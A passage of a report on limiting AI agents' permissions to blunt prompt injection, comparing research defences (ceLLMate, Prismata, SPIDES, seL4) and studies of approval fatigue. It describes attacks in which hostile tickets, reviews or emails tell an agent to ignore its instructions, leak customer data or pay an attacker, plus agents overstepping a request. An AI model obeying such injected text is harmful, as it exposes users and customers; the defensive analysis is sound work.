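The attacker could ask for less, such as a reply that quotes the last five tickets about the same printer. The agent is allowed to read those tickets, so its draft might include other customers' names and addresses. If an employee skims the draft and sends it, the attacker receives that information.

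The shop can prevent this by starting a fresh run for each ticket and giving the agent access to only that ticket. The draft then can't include details from other customers' tickets, but the agent also can't notice that thirty people have reported the same fault.

| What happens | Agent in the worker's browser | Agent with its own limited account |
|---|---|---|
| A ticket tells the agent to export the customer list | It could export and send the list | It can't reach the list |
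| A ticket asks for a new email address on another customer's account | It could make the change, and the attacker could then reset the password | It can only draft a reply that wrongly promises the change |
| A ticket asks for other customers' tickets | It could send them | They could appear in a draft, unless each run covers one ticket |
| The agent promises a refund the shop doesn't offer | The customer could receive the promise at once | An employee has a chance to correct it |
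| The agent marks a smoking printer as routine | The customer waits | The customer waits |
| The shop investigates afterwards | The records show the worker's name | The records show what the agent drafted and who sent it |

Giving the agent its own account doesn't stop it from marking a ticket about a smoking printer as routine, because it can set the wrong priority without special permission. Someone has to check a sample of the tickets marked as routine, or a simple rule could send any ticket that mentions smoke or fire straight to a person.

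A separate account can also fail if the organisation doesn't keep checking the tools the agent uses. In a hypothetical example from the joint government guidance, a ticket agent uses a scheduling tool from another company. The organisation gives the tool broad access at the start and never reviews that access. When an attacker takes over the tool, the agent still relies on the old permissions, and the attacker moves on to other agents that handle billing and refunds. Microsoft's sixth step, a fresh check on every request, addresses this weakness.

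With the limited account, the agent saves the shop's employees typing and sorting. They still have to read and send each reply, issue refunds, change customers' details and look up anything the agent needs from another system.

Suppose one draft in 500 contains a harmful mistake. At 200 drafts a day, that is two mistakes every five working days. If reviewers catch 90% of them, one reaches a customer about every 25 working days. If reviewers grow bored and catch only half, one reaches a customer about every five working days. These rates are invented, but NIST's staff describe the same danger, comparing it to an attack in which criminals flood someone's phone with sign-in requests until the person approves one without thinking.

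Attackers can also target the approval step. According to Borah, the ClaudeBleed flaw let them repeat approvals until the software accepted one, and change the page so that the agent misunderstood what it was approving. In the ticket system, the employee sends the reply from their own account, which the agent can't use, so a hijacked agent can't approve its own draft. The shop could also have the ticket system hold any reply that contains an email address other than the customer's, which would catch some leaks that a tired reviewer misses.

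## What do narrower limits cost, and can software lower the cost?

Narrower limits prevent the agent from finishing some tasks, cost some money and take up a good deal of the user's attention. Several research systems limit what an agent can do inside an account. In tests, they stopped most or all attacks, and the agent still finished most of the tasks it could finish without the limits. But each system relies on website owners to describe their pages, on language models to judge what a task needs, or on users to read approval prompts carefully.

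### Why limits on whole accounts are coarse

The agent needs to be signed in to the shop account to reorder the ink cartridge, but the same session also lets it change the password, add a delivery address and read years of past orders. Signing out of the mailbox and the bank doesn't prevent any of this, and the agent can't place the order if the user signs out of the shop.

Forbidding certain clicks is not an easy fix, because the same click can do different things on different pages. An agent can also reach a page by many routes. When Meng, Feng and colleagues blocked an agent from opening one site directly, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

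### Filtering requests with ceLLMate

Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CELLMATE*, therefore check the requests that the browser sends to a site instead of the agent's clicks. However the agent reaches the button, placing an order sends the shop a recognisable request. Their system, ceLLMate, is a Chrome extension that allows or blocks each request. For the ink errand, it would work like this:

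1. The shop publishes an "agent sitemap", a list that matches requests to meanings such as "view basket" or "place order".
2. The shop, or another trusted party, writes policies from that list. One might allow an order only if the total is below an amount the user chooses.
3. A language model reads the user's request and the list of policies, but no web pages, and picks the smallest set of policies that would complete the task.
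4. The user checks the chosen policies and amounts, and confirms them.
5. The extension blocks any listed request that those policies don't allow, such as a password change.

This comes close to the ideal permission for the ink errand, "buy one cartridge for under forty dollars". The extension can also count orders, so that an agent with a 50-dollar cap can't place two 49-dollar orders. Hossen's check compares requests with the user's task in a similar way, but at the service instead of in the browser.

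Meng and colleagues tested how well models choose policies on 209 tasks in shopping, travel and software development. Three leading models of the time chose the right set in at least 94% of tasks in every category. They did less well when they also had to fill in details such as a price limit, getting 81% to 97% of those shopping tasks right. One model confused a wish list with a shopping basket. Mistakes like this can block a legitimate task or allow more than the user wanted, so the confirmation step matters.

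For the security test, Meng and colleagues used GitLab and assumed that an attacker had taken over the agent completely. They wrote 12 scripts that carried out attacks directly, such as deleting a project or adding the attacker as a collaborator. The user's task needed only permission to read and write comments on issues. ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks, each of which required an action outside that permission, but it would have let an abusive comment through.

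The filter increased the time a series of pages took to load by between 7.25% and 15%, adding about one to two seconds to a 14-second load. Meng and colleagues did not measure how many whole tasks an agent finishes with the filter on, so its effect on the agent's usefulness is unknown. The design also requires the user to name the site. ceLLMate would reject "reorder the black ink cartridge I bought last spring" because the request doesn't name the shop.

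### Labelling a page with Prismata

ceLLMate needs each site to publish a sitemap. Villa, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Prismata*, describe a system that works on existing pages without any help from their owners.

A web page is a set of nested boxes. The account settings button, for example, might sit inside a menu, inside a header, inside the page. For each button, link and form field, Prismata gives a language model the user's task and the chain of boxes around that element, and nothing else from the page. The model decides whether the task needs the element. In an example from the paper, a user asks an agent to order a bow tie, and a hostile review contains an instruction to reset the user's password. The review isn't part of the chain around the account settings button, so it can't influence the decision about that button. The model decides that ordering a bow tie doesn't require account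 settings, so Prismata disables the button.

Some elements sit inside content that strangers wrote, such as a link in a review. Prismata reads the chain of elements around such a link, starting with the outermost. If it finds a sign such as the heading "Reviews", it marks everything inside as outside content before reading any of it. It then removes that content, or leaves it readable but not clickable if the task needs it. To see how often this could fail, Villa and colleagues checked 90,408 pieces of outside content from real pages. Only 1,086 contained anything an agent could click or fill in, and all but 94 of those had a warning sign in an element further out.

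In tests with pop-ups that tried to lure the agent into clicking, Prismata reduced the attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%, averaged over three kinds of pop-up. When there was no attack, it also reduced the share of tasks the agent finished from 29.9% to 26.6%, so the agent lost about one in nine of the tasks it could otherwise do.

Under attack, the agent finished 23.0% of its tasks with Prismata and 4.5% without it, because an agent that follows a pop-up usually abandons its original task.

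The agent in these tests ran on a small model, gpt-5.4-mini, which explains part of the high attack success rate. Pop-ups are also easy for this kind of defence to handle because no errand needs them. In a separate set of 21 attacks, including an attempt to change the user's email address, one succeeded without Prismata and none with it, which is too small a difference to show much either way. Prismata reads only text, so it doesn't cover instructions hidden in images.

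The extra labelling also takes time and money. In matched runs of 20 tasks, model requests took about two and a half times as long in total, rising from roughly 1,650 seconds to 4,130, although some can run in parallel. The estimated cost rose by 47%, from $1.11 to $1.62. Prismata kept the cost from rising much further by reusing labels on pages with the same layout.

### Tracking information with SPIDES

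Prismata determines which buttons a task needs. SPIDES, which Zverev and colleagues published in October 2026, tracks what the agent has read and restricts its actions accordingly.

In SPIDES, the user keeps a list of sites whose owners they trust and has accounts only on those sites. Each owner puts two labels on each part of their pages. The first shows whether the owner vouches for the content. A shop would vouch for a price, for example, but not for a customer review. The second shows who may receive the content. A product name is public, but only the user and the shop may receive saved card details. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public.

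At the start of a task, SPIDES shows the agent only trusted, public content and replaces everything else with placeholders. The agent can pass a placeholder to a second model that has no tools, for example to summarise a review for the user, and the result comes back as another placeholder. The agent can also request the hidden content, but SPIDES then treats everything the agent does afterwards as possibly influenced by it.

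Before most actions, SPIDES checks one or both of these conditions:

- **Trusted action:** nothing untrusted is in what the agent has seen or in what it is about to send.
- **Permitted flow:** the destination is allowed to receive all the private information the agent has seen or is about to send.

Clicking, submitting a form or opening an address on a trusted site requires a trusted action, because the user may have an account there. Typing without submitting and any action on an untrusted site need to meet only one of the two conditions. If an action fails the check, SPIDES asks the user to approve it.

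Zverev and colleagues illustrate the labels with a shop page that sells earbuds for £79. The page shows a saved card and includes a review with text instructing the agent to ignore its instructions and email an attacker. The table shows how the rule applies to several actions the agent might take there.

| What the agent does | What SPIDES does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the earbuds without looking at the review | Allows it | Nothing untrusted has reached the agent |
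| Looks at the card details, then buys | Allows it | The card details are private but trusted |
| Reads the review, then clicks "Buy" | Asks the user | The review may have influenced the purchase |
| Reads the review, then tries to send an email | Asks the user | The review may have influenced the email |
| Reads the review and the card details, then opens the attacker's site | Asks the user | The attacker's site may not receive the card details |
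| Reads both, then types the card details into the shop's public review form | Allows the typing but asks before submitting | The shop may receive the card details, but the review may have influenced the post |
| Looks only at the card details, then enters them at the wrong shop by mistake | Allows it | Nothing untrusted influenced the agent |

The last row is relevant to the agent's own mistakes, the other kind of failure in this report. SPIDES does not catch them, because it lets an agent send private information anywhere if no untrusted content has influenced it. Signing out of an account protects against both these mistakes and manipulation by untrusted content.

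### How SPIDES performed

Zverev and colleagues built a test called MicroNet, with 28 linked websites, 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They made the attacks deliberately harsh. In most of them, once hostile instructions reached the main model, the test software replaced the model's next steps with the attacker's. Those attacks didn't test whether the model would resist, so the high success rates without a defence don't predict what would happen to a real user.

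SPIDES blocked every attack with all five models tested, and the agents finished between 67.1% and 86.1% of the ordinary tasks. The next table compares these results with those of the same agents without a defence.

| Model | Tasks finished without a defence | Tasks finished with SPIDES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% |
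| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% |

Three of the models had task completion rates 5 to 11 percentage points lower with SPIDES. Opus 5.5 finished more tasks with it, because Anthropic's safety filters had stopped the model from handling attachments that contained passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid those attachments from the main model. Tasks also cost about twice as much to run with SPIDES, at an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 each, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without a defence.

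A simpler rule interferes less with the agent's work but stops fewer attacks. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes SOPGuard, which asks the user before the agent carries data from one site to another. In the paper's own tests, SOPGuard slowed the agent by 2% to 6% and did not measurably reduce the number of tasks finished. But on MicroNet, 53% to 73% of attacks succeeded against it. In one attack, a private message contained instructions for the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into the user's public profile on the same social network. No data crossed between sites, so SOPGuard allowed it in all 25 runs, while SPIDES stopped it every time.

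SPIDES's result of zero depends on correct labels. If a shop marks its reviews as trusted, a hostile review can make the agent buy something without asking the user. The labels also can't always distinguish between people who use the same site, so SPIDES may let the agent send private information to the wrong person there. Zverev and colleagues also assumed a user who approves every legitimate request and refuses every one that an attacker has influenced. Across the five models, SPIDES asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task.

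### How carefully do people read approval prompts?

In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic calls it "approval fatigue" when people see so many prompts that they stop paying attention to them. The best figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they do push back when the question seems worth their time.

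Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent, and replaced one harmless request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing prompts with that check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. They caught only one dangerous command in seven, which is far from perfect, but people may do better with a browsing agent because "Buy one ink cartridge for 35 dollars" is easier to judge than a computer command.

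Better prompts help users judge an agent's requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. An injected note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. A prompt that shows only the next step hides the problem, because the recipient and the file name both look right.

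Volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt and 24.2% with the best design, which repeated the user's original instruction and explained what the file contained. That design took about twice as long to answer, 33 seconds instead of 16, and people approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests, 85.8% instead of 91.7%. Much of the improvement came from giving people more information. A plain log of the agent's steps cut unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the study was too small to show that the best design worked better than the log.

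People also allowed too much in Wu and colleagues' study of data permissions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions shown to them in ordinary prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or tiredness, so a product shouldn't treat it as a sign that the user wants the same choice made automatically next time.

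These results weaken the assumption behind SPIDES's perfect score. An agent that completes 1,000 tasks a year would show its user about 1,840 prompts, which would take about 17 hours to read at 33 seconds each. Under the invented rates used earlier, the same agent would be hijacked about once in twenty years. If each hijack produced one prompt, the user would see about 37,000 legitimate prompts for every malicious one. Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, and people still missed a quarter of the unsafe ones with the best design, so few would stay alert when malicious prompts are this much rarer.

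Part of SPIDES's protection doesn't depend on the user, however. If the agent never looks at the review, the review can't affect the purchase, and the user has no prompt to answer wrongly. In 41 of MicroNet's 56 tasks, the agent could choose all its actions without knowing what the hidden content said. Reordering a particular cartridge is such a task, but "buy whichever cartridge has the best reviews" is not. The agents still looked at hidden content between 1.1 and 2.7 times per task on average, so a precise request reduces the number of prompts but may not eliminate them.

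### What happens when only the permissions change

Besides narrowing permissions, most of these systems hide text, add models and interrupt the user, so it is hard to tell how much the narrower permissions achieve by themselves. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) comes closer to isolating their effect.

Alhindi ran an agent on seL4, a small operating system core whose main security properties are mathematically proven. A program on seL4 can use only the functions it has permission to use, whatever the model outputs. The agent did simulated banking and office chat tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. In one version it could use every function, and in the other only those the task needed. Both versions used the same model and showed it the same instructions and list of functions.

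| | Every function allowed | Only the functions the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 48% | 7% |
| Tasks finished, no attack | 68% | 58% |
| Tasks finished, under attack | 46% | 43% |

During the attacks, the agent tried 2,095 times to follow the attacker's instructions by using a function it didn't have. seL4 blocked every attempt, and no one had to approve anything.

Alhindi ran only 37 tasks without an attack, three times each, which is too few to tell whether the drop from 68% to 58% was chance or a real effect of the limits. Some tasks failed because the model tried a function it could see but not use, so a product that showed it only the permitted functions might fail fewer tasks.

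Other features of the test make it a best case. Alhindi took the permissions from the benchmark's own solutions, whereas a real user would have to guess in advance and would probably allow more. The model, gpt-4o-mini, is old and easy to fool. The agent also called functions with clear names, such as "send_money", instead of clicking through web pages. When a script replaced the model and made every call the attack needed, the attack success rate under the narrow permissions rose to 27%.

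Alhindi also tested a team of agents that pays a company's suppliers. Each agent kept to Meta's Rule of Two, but they passed text to one another. A hostile email led the team to change a supplier's bank details in 7 of 40 runs. Alhindi then replaced the email-reading agent with a simple program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier, and the attack never worked after that. A user who splits an errand between two conversations gets the same protection by carrying over only the cartridge's name.

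### Attacks that use only permitted actions

Every attack that got past the narrow permissions in Alhindi's test used functions the user's task needed. About half used "send_money", which the agent needed to pay a bill, and made the attacker the recipient. A limit on the recipient or the amount would stop many of these attacks, but some use only actions the user wouldn't want to forbid.

The simplest attack that works within the agent's limits is a fake review. If a user asks for the best-reviewed cartridge under 40 dollars, a seller can post false praise and the agent will buy a poor cartridge from the right shop, with the right card, for 39 dollars. Villa and colleagues say least privilege can't address this, and regard it as a problem for the shops that publish the reviews.

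Sellers can influence an agent in many ways. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes an earlier test, ABxLab, that changed prices, ratings, product order and persuasive phrases, and found large, predictable shifts in what agents chose. Sellers can also alter a picture. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), researchers slightly altered a photo of a watch made of sweets so that a model would process it as an Apple Watch. OpenAI's Atlas browser, since retired, recommended the watch as "more premium" than competing products.

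The victim can also be an honest seller. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) tests whether a malicious review can make the agent cancel a purchase. The attack counts as successful only if the agent actually removes the product or cancels the purchase. An agent that can add products to a basket can usually remove them too, so a limit that prevented this would also interfere with ordinary shopping.

SPIDES blocked the attacks in MicroNet that used false information instead of instructions, but only by asking its perfect user. A real user would see a request to buy the kind of product they had asked for and would have no way to tell that a fake review had led the agent to it.

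Even without an attacker, agents can do more than the user asked. The software developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did this while staying within their permissions. If the user asks for one cartridge and the agent orders a pack of six for 38 dollars, a 40-dollar spending cap won't stop the order.

Permission limits still determine how much such a failure can cost. Under the 40-dollar cap, an agent fooled by a fake review can spend no more than 40 dollars on a disappointing cartridge. The user can reduce the risk further by naming the exact product and seller, which leaves the agent less to decide, or by checking both before the order goes through.

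### Comparing the costs

The table compares the main results. In the two middle columns, the first figure is without the limit and the second is with it.

| System | Agent and test | Ordinary tasks finished | Attacks that succeeded | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ceLLMate | Attack scripts on GitLab | Not measured | With the limit, none of 12 | A sitemap and policies for each site |
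| Prismata | gpt-5.4-mini on WebArena, with pop-ups | 29.9%, 26.6% | 85.5%, 0.7% | More model requests for each page |
| SPIDES | GPT-5.6 Sol on MicroNet | 91%, 86% | 96%, 0% | Labels from site owners and a careful user |
| seL4 | gpt-4o-mini on AgentDojo | 68%, 58% | 48%, 7% | The right permissions for each task |

These figures shouldn't be used to rank the systems. Prismata loses the fewest percentage points, but its agent finished under a third of its tasks to begin with. Of the tasks each agent could finish before, Prismata lost about 11%, SPIDES about 5% and seL4 about 15%, though the seL4 loss might be due to chance. The attacks differ even more. A pop-up that the agent may ignore is a much weaker test than software that makes the agent obey.

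How much a defence reduces task completion can depend heavily on the tasks used to test it. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that hides strangers' text from the agent and lets it ask a second model about that text. The second model can answer only with simple values, such as a number, a date, or yes or no. On ten websites built for the study, agents finished as many tasks with the defence as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. When Zverev and colleagues later ran the same method on MicroNet, GPT-5.6 Sol finished about 68% of tasks, compared with 91% without a defence. Many of the MicroNet tasks needed answers in words, which the method doesn't allow.

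None of these studies measures the effect of signing out of accounts, the limit that users can apply today. How much this hinders the agent depends on the task. Signing out of the bank makes no difference when the agent is buying ink with a card saved at the shop. Signing out of the mailbox adds a minute if the shop emails a code, and it prevents the agent from doing tasks such as sorting the inbox.

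A household may lose less time to failed tasks than to reading prompts. If SPIDES makes an agent fail at 50 more errands out of 1,000 in a year, and each takes the user five minutes to do by hand, the user loses about four hours. Reading the prompts carefully would take about 17 hours. A limit that the software enforces without asking, such as a spending cap or a missing permission, avoids most of that reading time.

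### What has reached users

ceLLMate, Prismata, SPIDES and Alhindi's seL4 system are research prototypes, and none of them has become part of a major browser. Anyone can download the code for ceLLMate and SPIDES, but without sitemaps or labels from the sites a person uses, they offer little protection there.

Google has gone furthest among the large browser makers. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design that keeps two lists of sites for each task: those the agent may read, and those where it may also click and type. A separate component, which receives no web content, decides which sites belong on each list. The first version kept only the list of sites where the agent may click and type. Another model checks each proposed action against the user's goal, using a description of the action instead of the page itself.

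By August 2026, Google was presenting these protections as part of Chrome's auto browse feature. Berschadski (2026) writes in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome confines the agent to sites relevant to its task and requires a person's approval before steps such as a payment or a mass email. Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives figures for how many attacks the protections block or how many tasks they prevent the agent from completing.

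Chrome's lists work by site, so they can keep an agent that is buying ink away from the user's bank, even if the user is logged in there. But a list that includes the shop allows both placing an order and changing the account password. Stopping the password change then depends on the model that checks actions or on the user noticing a prompt.

Anthropic has also released its auto mode to users, and in October it announced that the mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Auto mode spares users most approval prompts, but it relies on a model's judgement and doesn't remove any permission from the account.

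Finer limits inside an account will probably take longer, because most of the designs require some work from website owners. The work for each site is modest. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules to mark all the untrusted parts of GitLab, Booking.com or Reddit, and they had some success getting a model to write such rules. But Meng and colleagues note that most websites took about two decades to adopt encrypted connections. They raise this as an objection to a rival approach, in which sites would build special interfaces for agents, but sitemaps could face the same delay.
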